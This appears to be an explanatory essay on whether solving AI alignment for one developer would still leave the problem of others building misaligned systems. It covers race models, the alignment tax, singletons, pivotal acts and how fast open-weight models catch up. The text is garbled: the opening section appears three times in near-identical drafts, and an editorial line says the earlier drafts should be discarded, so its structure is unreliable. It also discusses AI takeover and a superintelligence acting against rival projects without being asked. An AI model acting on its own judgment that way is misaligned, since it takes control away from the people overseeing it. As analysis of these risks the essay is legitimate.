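# If AI alignment were solved, would preventing misaligned AI remain a problem? One dominant power or many

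## How does aligning an AI system differ from preventing misaligned ones?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its makers intend. Researchers study it mainly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. A superintelligence with aims that nobody wanted could take control of the world from people and keep it. Preventing this is partly a technical problem, because developers must learn how to build systems that do what they intend, and partly a political one, because every developer who could build a superintelligence must then use those methods.

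Suppose one company has a very powerful AI system that reliably does what its operators tell it to do. The system does not resist shutdown, mislead its operators or gather power they have not given it. Five other companies are about a year away from being able to train systems as powerful as this one is today. They lack the method that made the leader's system safe, and some of them doubt they need it. The leader has solved the alignment problem for itself, but that does not make the other companies' systems any safer. Unless the five learn the method and use it, or somebody stops them, the world must be able to withstand whatever they release.

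In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines two people building AI. The first works carefully and solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone. The second, an admirer of the first, builds another AI sloppily, and everyone dies. Dynomight concludes that if AI is dangerous by default, somebody has to prevent unsafe systems from appearing anywhere, forever. The obvious ways to do this are regulation, secrecy about research, limits on access to AI hardware and worldwide surveillance. A better training method doesn't provide any of these, and Dynomight suspects that they may be harder to achieve than alignment itself.

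"For all time" is the most doubtful part of the conclusion. Prevention would be needed only until society became robust enough to limit the harm one unsafe system could do. Dynomight considers this using a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. People in that world could give up their cities. At the average density of the continental United States, about 1,200 people would be within the heavy-damage radius of the most powerful warhead in the American stockpile. Manhattan is about 670 times as dense. Dynomight thinks dispersal would work less well against an AI, because it would be smarter than its victims and would look for a way around the defense, such as a virus that birds carry between settlements.

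The comparison so far has been between an unsafe AI and people who have no AI of their own. Alignment research becomes relevant to prevention if a safe system might act as a guardian. But Dynomight points out that many ways of making a system safe also make it a poor guard. A rival without limits will outwit a system with deliberately limited abilities. A system that only answers questions cannot intervene, and one that its makers have sealed off from the world cannot keep anyone from stealing launch codes. If safety makes the guardian any less effective, a builder who does without it can overtake. The guardian must then stop everyone else from building or keep its head start indefinitely, unless the most capable safe system is as capable as any system can be. Stopping everyone else from building is the best-known example of a "pivotal act", an action that greatly and lastingly improves the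 odds of a good future.

This is a good argument against relying on a single guardian of roughly equal strength. It is weaker when the safe systems are more numerous or have far more computing power, because the side with most of the resources could win despite a handicap in design.

### Intent alignment and value alignment

People use the word "alignment" for two different aims, and achieving each leaves a different problem unsolved. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This aim, called intent alignment, concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned.

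Christiano says an aligned assistant might build an unaligned AI by mistake while trying to build an aligned one. So the leading company's success in aligning one system doesn't guarantee that the next will be aligned, even if the first does most of the design work. Christiano also calls his definition of alignment, that an AI is trying to do what its operator H wants, extremely imprecise. There is no settled account of what it means for an AI to "try", and "what H wants" is even harder to define.

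The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked on the safety of superintelligence before most of today's leading AI companies existed. Its researchers have tended to use "alignment" more broadly, to mean the whole technical task of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. They are among the most pessimistic about that task and about stopping other developers.

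Value alignment is more ambitious than intent alignment. A value-aligned system acts on good values of its own, even where its operator would not. It would therefore refuse to help a malicious operator do harm, while an intent-aligned system would help competently.

The difference matters a great deal to the five rivals because an obedient system serves any owner. If the leading company sells copies of it, or a thief takes one, the new holder may get the same obedience, and the original will act against the rivals only if somebody orders it to. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to be obedient in this way. He argues that the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. Following instructions also looks like the easier target and lets developers correct errors as they go. Herd doubts that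 those in charge will dare to use such a system against other projects. If they don't, AGI spreads to more and more owners. His point about motives seems right to me only for a typical owner; it does not rule out a government or company that binds itself in advance.

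## How does aligning an AI system differ from preventing misaligned ones?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its makers intend. Researchers study it mainly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. A superintelligence with aims nobody wanted could take control of the world from people and keep it. Preventing this is partly a technical problem, because developers must learn how to build systems that do what they intend. It is also a political problem, because every developer who could build a superintelligence must then use that knowledge.

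Suppose one company has solved the alignment problem for its own very powerful AI system. The system reliably does what its operators tell it to do, and does not resist shutdown, mislead them or gather power they have not given it. Five other companies will be able to train systems as powerful as this one in about a year, but they lack the method that made it safe, and some of them doubt they need it. The first company's aligned system does not by itself make theirs any safer. To prevent harm from those systems, the five must learn the method and use it, somebody must stop them, or the world must be able to withstand whatever they release.

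In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a careful builder who solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone. An admirer then builds another AI sloppily, and everyone dies. Dynomight concludes that if AI is dangerous by default, someone has to keep unsafe systems from appearing anywhere, forever. The obvious ways to do this are regulation, secrecy about research, limits on access to AI hardware and worldwide surveillance. A better way of training AI doesn't provide any of these, and Dynomight suspects that these measures may be harder to achieve than alignment.

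The most doubtful part of the conclusion is that prevention must last "for all time." If society became robust enough that one unsafe system could do only limited harm, prevention would be needed only until then. Dynomight considers this with a thought experiment from philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and a battery. People in that world could leave their cities and spread out. At the average density of the continental United States, the most powerful warhead in the American stockpile would catch about 1,200 people within its radius of heavy damage; Manhattan is about 670 times as dense. Dynomight expects dispersal to work less well against an AI, which would be smarter than its victims and would look for a way around the defense, such as a virus that birds carry between settlements.

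That comparison sets an unsafe AI against people who have no AI of their own. A safe system might act as a guardian, so alignment research is relevant to prevention. But Dynomight points out that many ways of making a system safe also make it a poor guard. A rival without limits will outwit a system with deliberately limited abilities. A system that only answers questions cannot intervene, and one that its makers have sealed off from the world cannot keep anyone from stealing launch codes. If safety makes the guardian even slightly less effective, a builder who ignores safety can overtake it. To prevent this, the guardian must stop everyone else from building rival systems (the usual example of a "pivotal act", an action that greatly and lastingly improves the odds of a good future) or keep its head start indefinitely, unless the most capable safe system is as capable as any system can be.

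This is a good argument against relying on a single guardian that is about as strong as the misaligned system it must stop. The argument is weaker if the safe systems are more numerous or have far more computing power, because with most of the resources they could still win despite a handicap in their design.

### Intent alignment and value alignment

People use the word "alignment" for two different aims, and achieving each leaves a different problem unsolved. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition, called intent alignment, covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned.

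Christiano points out that an aligned assistant could still make mistakes, such as building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So the leading company could align its present system and still fail to align the next, even if the present one does most of the design work. Christiano also calls his definition of alignment extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI, and "what H wants" is even harder to define.

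The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000, was working on the safety of superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its researchers have tended to use "alignment" more broadly, to mean the whole technical task of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. They are among the most pessimistic about both that task and stopping other developers.

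Value alignment is a more ambitious aim than intent alignment. A value-aligned system acts on good values of its own, even when its operator would not, so it refuses a vicious order that an intent-aligned system would try to carry out.

An obedient system serves any owner. If the leading company sells copies of it, the copies will obey their buyers, and the original will act against the five rivals only if somebody orders it to. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to be obedient. He argues that the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. Instruction-following also seems easier to achieve, and it lets developers correct errors as they go. Herd is unsure that those in charge would dare to use such a system against other projects. If they do not, he expects AGI to spread to more and more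 owners.

A system with good values of its own might act against the rivals without being asked, but whether it should is a hard question. A commenter on Herd's essay wrote that an aligned superintelligence would, at a minimum, have to block unaligned ones. This causes no conflict if the public supports it. Otherwise, the system can either leave the dangerous projects alone and prevent nothing, or fight people over them, after which they will no longer regard it as good. The system could lose the public's trust and still be right, but the commenter adds that people disagree about which values are correct, and that if developers chose badly, the mistake might be irreversible.

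*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the worry about obedience further. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

The two drafts above broke off partway and should be discarded. The complete section follows.

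## How does aligning an AI system differ from preventing misaligned ones?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its makers intend. Researchers mainly study it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. A superintelligence with aims that nobody wanted could take control of the world from people and keep it. Preventing this is partly a technical problem, because developers must learn how to build systems that do what they intend. It is also a political problem, because every developer who could build a superintelligence must then use what the others have learned.

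Suppose one company has a very powerful AI system that reliably does what its operators tell it. The system does not resist shutdown, mislead its operators or gather power they have not given it. Within about a year, five other companies will be able to train systems as powerful as the leader's is today. They lack the method that made the leader's system safe, and some of them doubt they need it. The leader has solved the alignment problem for itself, but its aligned system does not by itself make the others' systems safer. The danger from those systems remains unless the five companies learn the method and use it, somebody stops them, or the world can withstand whatever they release.

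In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a careful builder who solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone. An admirer then builds another one sloppily, and everyone dies. Dynomight concludes that if AI is dangerous by default, somebody has to keep unsafe systems from appearing anywhere, forever. The obvious ways to do this are regulation, secrecy about research, limits on access to AI hardware and worldwide surveillance. A better way of training an AI doesn't put any of these in place, and Dynomight suspects that they may be harder to achieve than alignment.

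"For all time" is the most doubtful part of the conclusion. Prevention could end if society became robust enough to limit the harm one unsafe system could do. Dynomight considers this using a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and a battery. People in that world could leave their cities and spread out. At the average density of the continental United States, about 1,200 people would be within the heavy-damage radius of the most powerful warhead in the American stockpile. Manhattan is about 670 times as dense. Dynomight expects dispersal to work less well against an AI, because the AI would be smarter than its victims and would look for a way around the defense, such as a virus that birds carry between settlements.

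That comparison sets an unsafe AI against people who have no AI of their own. A safe system might act as their guardian, so alignment research does bear on prevention. But Dynomight points out that many ways of making a system safe also make it a poor guard. A system with deliberately limited abilities will be outwitted by a rival without limits. A system that only answers questions cannot intervene, and one sealed off from the world cannot keep anyone from stealing launch codes. If safety makes the guardian even slightly less effective, a builder who does without it can overtake. To prevent this, the guardian must either stop everyone else from building their own systems (the usual example of a "pivotal act", an action that greatly and lastingly improves the odds of a good future) or keep its head start indefinitely, unless the most capable safe system is as capable as any system can be.

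This is a good argument against relying on one guardian AI that is about as strong as its opponent. It is weaker when the safe systems are more numerous or have far more computing power, because they could then win despite a handicap in their design.

### Intent alignment and value alignment

People use "alignment" for two different aims, and achieving each leaves a different problem unsolved. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This is intent alignment, and it concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned.

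Christiano notes that an aligned assistant might still make mistakes, such as building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So even if the leading company's aligned system does most of the design work on its successor, the successor may not be aligned. Christiano also calls his definition of alignment extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI, and "what H wants" is even harder to define.

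The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was working on the safety of superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its researchers have tended to use "alignment" more broadly, to mean the whole technical task of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct toward a chosen goal. They are among the most pessimistic about that task and about stopping other developers from building misaligned AI.

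Value alignment is more ambitious than intent alignment. A value-aligned system acts on good values of its own, even when its operator would not, so it refuses a vicious order that an intent-aligned system would try to carry out.

The difference matters a great deal for the five rivals, because an obedient system serves any owner. If the leading company sells copies, they will obey their buyers. The original will act against the rivals only if somebody orders it to. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to be obedient. He argues that the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. Instruction-following also looks easier to achieve, and it lets developers correct errors as they go. Herd is unsure whether those in charge would dare to use such a system against other projects. If they don't,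 he expects AGI to spread to more and more owners.

A system with good values of its own might act against the rivals without being asked, but whether it should is a hard question. A commenter on Herd's essay argues that an aligned superintelligence would, at a minimum, have to block unaligned ones. If the public supports this, there is no conflict. If the public does not, the system can either leave the dangerous projects alone and fail to prevent anything, or fight people over them, in which case they will no longer regard it as good. The system could lose the public's trust and still be right, but the commenter adds that people disagree about which values are correct, and that if developers chose badly, the mistake might be irreversible.

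*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving intent alignment, which would make AI systems obedient to their owners, would not lower existential risk ("x-risk") enough and might even raise it. It argues that researchers should aim instead for values that a society has chosen democratically. But cautious owners could also use obedient systems to prevent misaligned AI, so the claim that these systems raise the risk needs a further premise, that careless or hostile owners will get them before cautious owners have made much use of them.

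### Four meanings of "solved"

"Alignment is solved" might mean only that one developer can do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adopts a similar definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He considers the problem solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits from them, and have so far avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that nobody intended to seek power become the dominant actors on the planet. He says this can come too late, because a rogue AI may already be loose when the first developer succeeds, or that developer may have too little power compared with less cautious ones. Carlsmith still thinks the milestone is worth aiming for, because whoever reaches it gains safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems, including the danger from other developers.

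Suppose the leading company publishes its method, but the method is costly. markovial and Dakara, who wrote a reference entry on the alignment tax, define it as the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. That cost can be money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance. The tax can range from zero, which leaves nobody a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance. Another reference entry, *Alignment tax*, reports that Christiano has distinguished two responses, getting developers to pay the tax and doing research that reduces it.

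Even a modest alignment tax leaves a problem when many developers have to accept it. If each of the five rivals has a 90 percent chance of accepting it, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With twenty rivals it is about 12 percent. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A frightening accident might persuade all of them to accept the tax, while a close race might lead them all to refuse. Still, an adoption rate that would be excellent for a public health measure may not be enough here if a single unsafe system can do irreparable harm.

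If an alignment method is public and free, developers have no commercial reason to go without it. Carlsmith describes a demanding version of this condition, "fully competitive safety", in which a careful developer can keep making its systems more powerful, up to the limits of what is possible, and still keep pace with extremely reckless competitors. He adds that nearly every developer has reason to want to stay in control of its own AI, so better information should persuade many of the reckless ones to be careful. Some developers will still apply the method badly, like Dynomight's sloppy builder, who made a mistake rather than skipping safety to save money. Others will not believe in the danger, and a rare few will want a destructive system.

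Finally, the phrase might mean that every powerful system is aligned by construction, no matter who builds it or how carelessly. Only in this sense does solving alignment remove the need for prevention by definition, since there would be no misaligned systems to prevent. But no developer can bring this about by perfecting a method for its own use. Either powerful AI would have to turn out aligned whatever its builders did, or somebody would have to ensure that nobody built it any other way, which is itself prevention. And if alignment meant obedience, the systems' owners could still come into conflict with each other.

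### The deployment problem, and one power or many

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky (2022) wrote that he and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser sometimes spoke of the "AI deployment problem". They meant how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to having their own. This problem begins before a system is released and continues afterward. Before the leading company knew that its system was safe, hurrying risked causing a catastrophe and waiting risked letting someone else cause one. Now that it knows, the remaining problem is what to do about its five rivals. In 2022 Karnofsky thought that the major labs wanted to do the right thing with an aligned system this powerful but had very little to say about what that would be. His own proposals, in later essays, rely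 on monitoring, security and the defensive use of safe systems.

What the company can do depends partly on how power is distributed in the world. In a unipolar outcome, one actor, human or AI, can decide the world's course. In a multipolar outcome, several actors of comparable power persist and none can overrule the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. It notes that such a scenario may come about by itself or because people aim for it for safety reasons.

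Beren's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts the same two futures. In the "monotheistic" one, everything depends on aligning a single dominant AI at the critical moment, and until then people should try to slow the race so that alignment research can catch up. Beren thinks leading Western labs are largely following this plan and calls it highly risky. In the "polytheistic" one, many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance, perhaps while copying themselves in rapidly growing numbers.

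*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton, a wider term than "unipolar", as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A friendly superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could meet this test. A moral code could too, if enough people followed it, favored others who did, and could detect and punish those who did not, because holdouts would then have an incentive to join.

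By the same reasoning, a treaty can be a singleton if its inspectors could find any violation and its members could always stop it, whichever state was responsible. Ordinary treaties fall well short of this because a powerful state can cheat or withdraw. Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so it need not be one machine or tyrant giving everyone orders. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, instead distinguishes futures shaped by one superintelligence from those shaped by several. A thousand superintelligences under one enforceable treaty would therefore be multipolar by the paper's definition but a singleton by Bostrom's.

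Preventing misaligned AI depends partly on how power is distributed, because stopping a dangerous project requires authority over whoever runs it. A single dominant power could forbid such projects everywhere without anyone's consent, if it wanted to. If there are many powers, they must agree on a prohibition and trust one another to keep it, and one refusal leaves a place where the work can continue. If the leading company's one-year lead turned out to be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, it could impose a rule on the other five. Otherwise it would have to persuade them, or persuade governments to act. Prevention can also concentrate power. A company that used its system to shut down every rival project, and could keep them shut, would have gone a long way toward becoming the dominant power, even if it had set out only to prevent an accident.

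## Why might a solution to alignment not be adopted by everyone?

Nobody would have to shut down the five rivals if they took up the leader's method of their own accord. Dynomight's conclusion, that somebody must keep unsafe AI from ever appearing, depends on at least one builder failing to do so. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Superhuman AI is dangerous unless its builders take special care.
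2. A method for making it safe exists, and at least one builder has it.
3. One builder's knowledge does not make anybody else's system safe.
4. Sooner or later, somebody will build a powerful system without the method, or will apply it badly.
5. One such system is enough for a catastrophe, even if safe systems already exist.

Dynomight assumes that AI is dangerous by default and that a safe method exists. That default might change if the method became part of the standard training software. A careless builder would then get a safe system, and making a dangerous one would take extra work.

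One developer's knowledge of how to align AI almost self-evidently doesn't make another developer's system safe. Whether one unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe depends on how well people with safe systems can defend themselves, not on who adopts the method. The remaining claim, that somebody will build AI without the method or apply it badly, is a prediction about people and companies, so examining their incentives is the way to test it.

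One reader who replied to Dynomight thinks nobody can prevent harmful AI in the long run. The reader argues that trying would mostly hold back ethical builders, because the others would continue in secret, and would rather see more work on tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials. The argument against prevention is strongest when rules are easy to evade.

### How a builder could end up with a misaligned system

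Some developers might not adopt a solution simply because they don't have access to it. The leading developer might keep the method secret to protect its business, or because the details would also help others build more powerful systems. A company could publish its alignment method and still closely guard its model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong protection for weights so that reckless actors cannot steal and deploy unsafe systems.

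A developer can also have the method and apply it badly. A technique that works on this year's systems may fail on more capable ones, and a developer that copied it from an old publication might not find out in time. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* suggests that researchers make it standard practice to say whether an alignment technique will keep working as systems improve. It also recommends that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release. Stronger incentives would do little for a developer that already wants a safe system and believes it has one; better tests and simpler tools would help more.

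Some developers will skip a working alignment method to save time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how competition pushes developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. It reproduces safety grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave seven AI companies in the summer of 2025. None got better than a D for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems. These grades are more than a year old and cover plans and research, so they don't show whether a company would refuse a working method if given one.

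Finally, someone can remove safeguards on purpose. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it promised to release the weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this would let other organizations host and change the model themselves. Anyone who can retrain a model can try to remove its refusals. But most people who do this want a more obedient system, so the usual result is a tool for misuse rather than an AI with its own aims. Retraining could still damage a model's alignment by accident, and a few people might want to damage it deliberately.

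### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when a developer benefits from taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

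Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

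s = µ/(en), if µ is less than en.

If µ is en or more, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

The quantity µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and it also captures the effect of an alignment method that lowers a team's score less. In the basic model, total safety lowers a team's score by one point. If it lowered the score by half a point, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. Five teams with maximum enmity would therefore all choose total safety once the range of their capabilities was at least five times the number of points they lost by being safe.

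The results change when the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If that lead is Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous. Setting µ = 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

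| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Adding teams then lowers the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

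The finding that ignorance is safest is less robust, because it assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck, so a better score only improves a state's odds. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

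In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race ends when one team wins, and the losers never build an AI. In the real world, a careful winner would still have to worry about the runner-up's AI a few months later, so the model is probably too optimistic for this question.

### How large must the alignment tax be before skipping pays?

Suppose two equally matched developers value success, disaster and a rival's success as the teams above do. Both have a method that makes their AI completely safe but slows them down. If both use it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one skips it, that developer's chance rises to 50 percent plus t, where t is the alignment tax measured as a lost chance of winning. A developer who skips the method and wins causes a disaster with probability d.

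When the other developer is careful, skipping pays if

et > d(½ + t).

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of beating the rival. The right side is the chance that the developer wins and causes a disaster. If e > d, solving for t gives t > d/(2(e − d)).

With e = 0.5 and d = 10 percent, t must exceed 12.5 percentage points. If each month of delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by five points, the developer does better by skipping the method when it takes more than two and a half months. A developer who thinks the risk is 1 percent will skip a method that takes about a week. One who thinks it is 25 percent will never skip, because even certain victory would not make up for the danger. The choice depends on the risk the developer believes in, so persuading doubtful rivals that the danger is real could increase adoption as much as making the method faster.

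The threshold falls if the other developer is already skipping, because losing to a careless rival is worse than losing to a careful one. In the first case, with a 10 percent risk, it drops from 2.5 months to about 1.8. If the tax is between those two figures, each developer will be careful if it expects the other to be, and careless otherwise. Credible assurances could then be enough to keep both safe.

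*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle range. In its simplest version, two players choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, and an unsafe player can lose everything. Both play unsafely if the chance of this loss is below about 52 percent, and both play safely if it is above about 92 percent. In between, either outcome is stable. The thresholds are this high because an unsafe player who avoids this loss earns 121.6 against a safe opponent, while two safe players earn only 59 each.

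Some models give countries less reason to be cautious. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each of two rival countries values its own capability minus some multiple of the other's. If alignment slows capability growth, both cut it to the minimum. But this measure leaves out the harm from a disaster, so nothing offsets the benefits of speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about how bad it is to lose the race.

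There is little evidence from real companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that American and Chinese developers are already minimizing the alignment tax, citing major labs that have shut down safety teams. Closing a team is a bad sign, but a company can move the work elsewhere, and a lab that cuts speculative research might still adopt a finished method.

Faster safety research would not necessarily stop firms from racing to develop AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to slow down, but under some conditions both still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

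### The arithmetic of many builders

Suppose most builders do adopt the method and it works well, but each of ten projects running powerful systems still has a 1 percent chance per year of a catastrophic failure. Over ten years, or 100 project-years, the chance of avoiding any catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one. To get that down to 1 percent, each project would have to cut its yearly risk a hundredfold, to about 0.01 percent. With fifty projects at the original risk, there would almost certainly be at least one catastrophe in the ten years.

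The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. If they all rely on the same method, a hidden flaw could make them fail together. In the extreme case where all ten always fail in the same year, they are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than a single project, and the ten-year risk is about 10 percent. But the catastrophe would probably be worse, because ten systems would be out of control at once.

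The other assumption is that the risk stays constant. If developers learned enough to halve their yearly risk every year, the ten-year total would be about 18 percent. But more capable systems could make each failure more likely or more serious. A long period at a modest risk can be more dangerous than a short period at a higher one, so it matters whether the yearly risk is falling.

Having more builders may also change each builder's incentives. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) explains the standard result that the temptation to defect grows with the size of a group if the gain from defecting and the total harm are fixed and each member bears only its share of the harm. This result doesn't apply to an AI that killed everyone, because its builder would lose everything however many competitors there were. More competitors could still weaken the case for caution, because a careful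 builder would be more likely to die in someone else's disaster anyway.

### How fast capability spreads

The number of builders depends on how long the leaders' abilities stay exclusive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by finding the first publicly available closed model to match an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real delay could be longer.

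These figures are not unusual. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. All of these lags are much shorter than the two years within which Eliezer Yudkowsky expects other actors to catch up with a leader.

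Downloading a model is much easier than training one, and a downloaded model comes with whatever alignment its developer gave it. The second-system argument depends more on other companies being able to train comparable systems of their own. Developers can speed this up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

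In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and used a gray market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

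China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and to open cooperation.

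People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, a US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reported that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

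Distillation could copy some of a model's good behavior along with its skills. But the developer doing the copying chooses which answers to keep, and the campaigns in the US advisory mostly targeted abilities such as coding and reasoning. Copying a model's answers would not reveal an alignment method that depends on how the model was trained or on tests of its internal workings. If the leader keeps such a method secret, rivals may catch up in capability well before they catch up in alignment.

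### Why self-interest might be enough

A misaligned AI is bad for the company that builds it, so even a builder who doesn't care about humanity has reason to want an AI that does what it is told. Pollution is different, because a factory can profit from it while people downstream are harmed. An AI that disobeys its owner is a poor product, and one that takes power takes it from its owner as well as everyone else. Ambitious and ruthless builders have even more reason to want control, since they are counting on the AI to carry out their plans.

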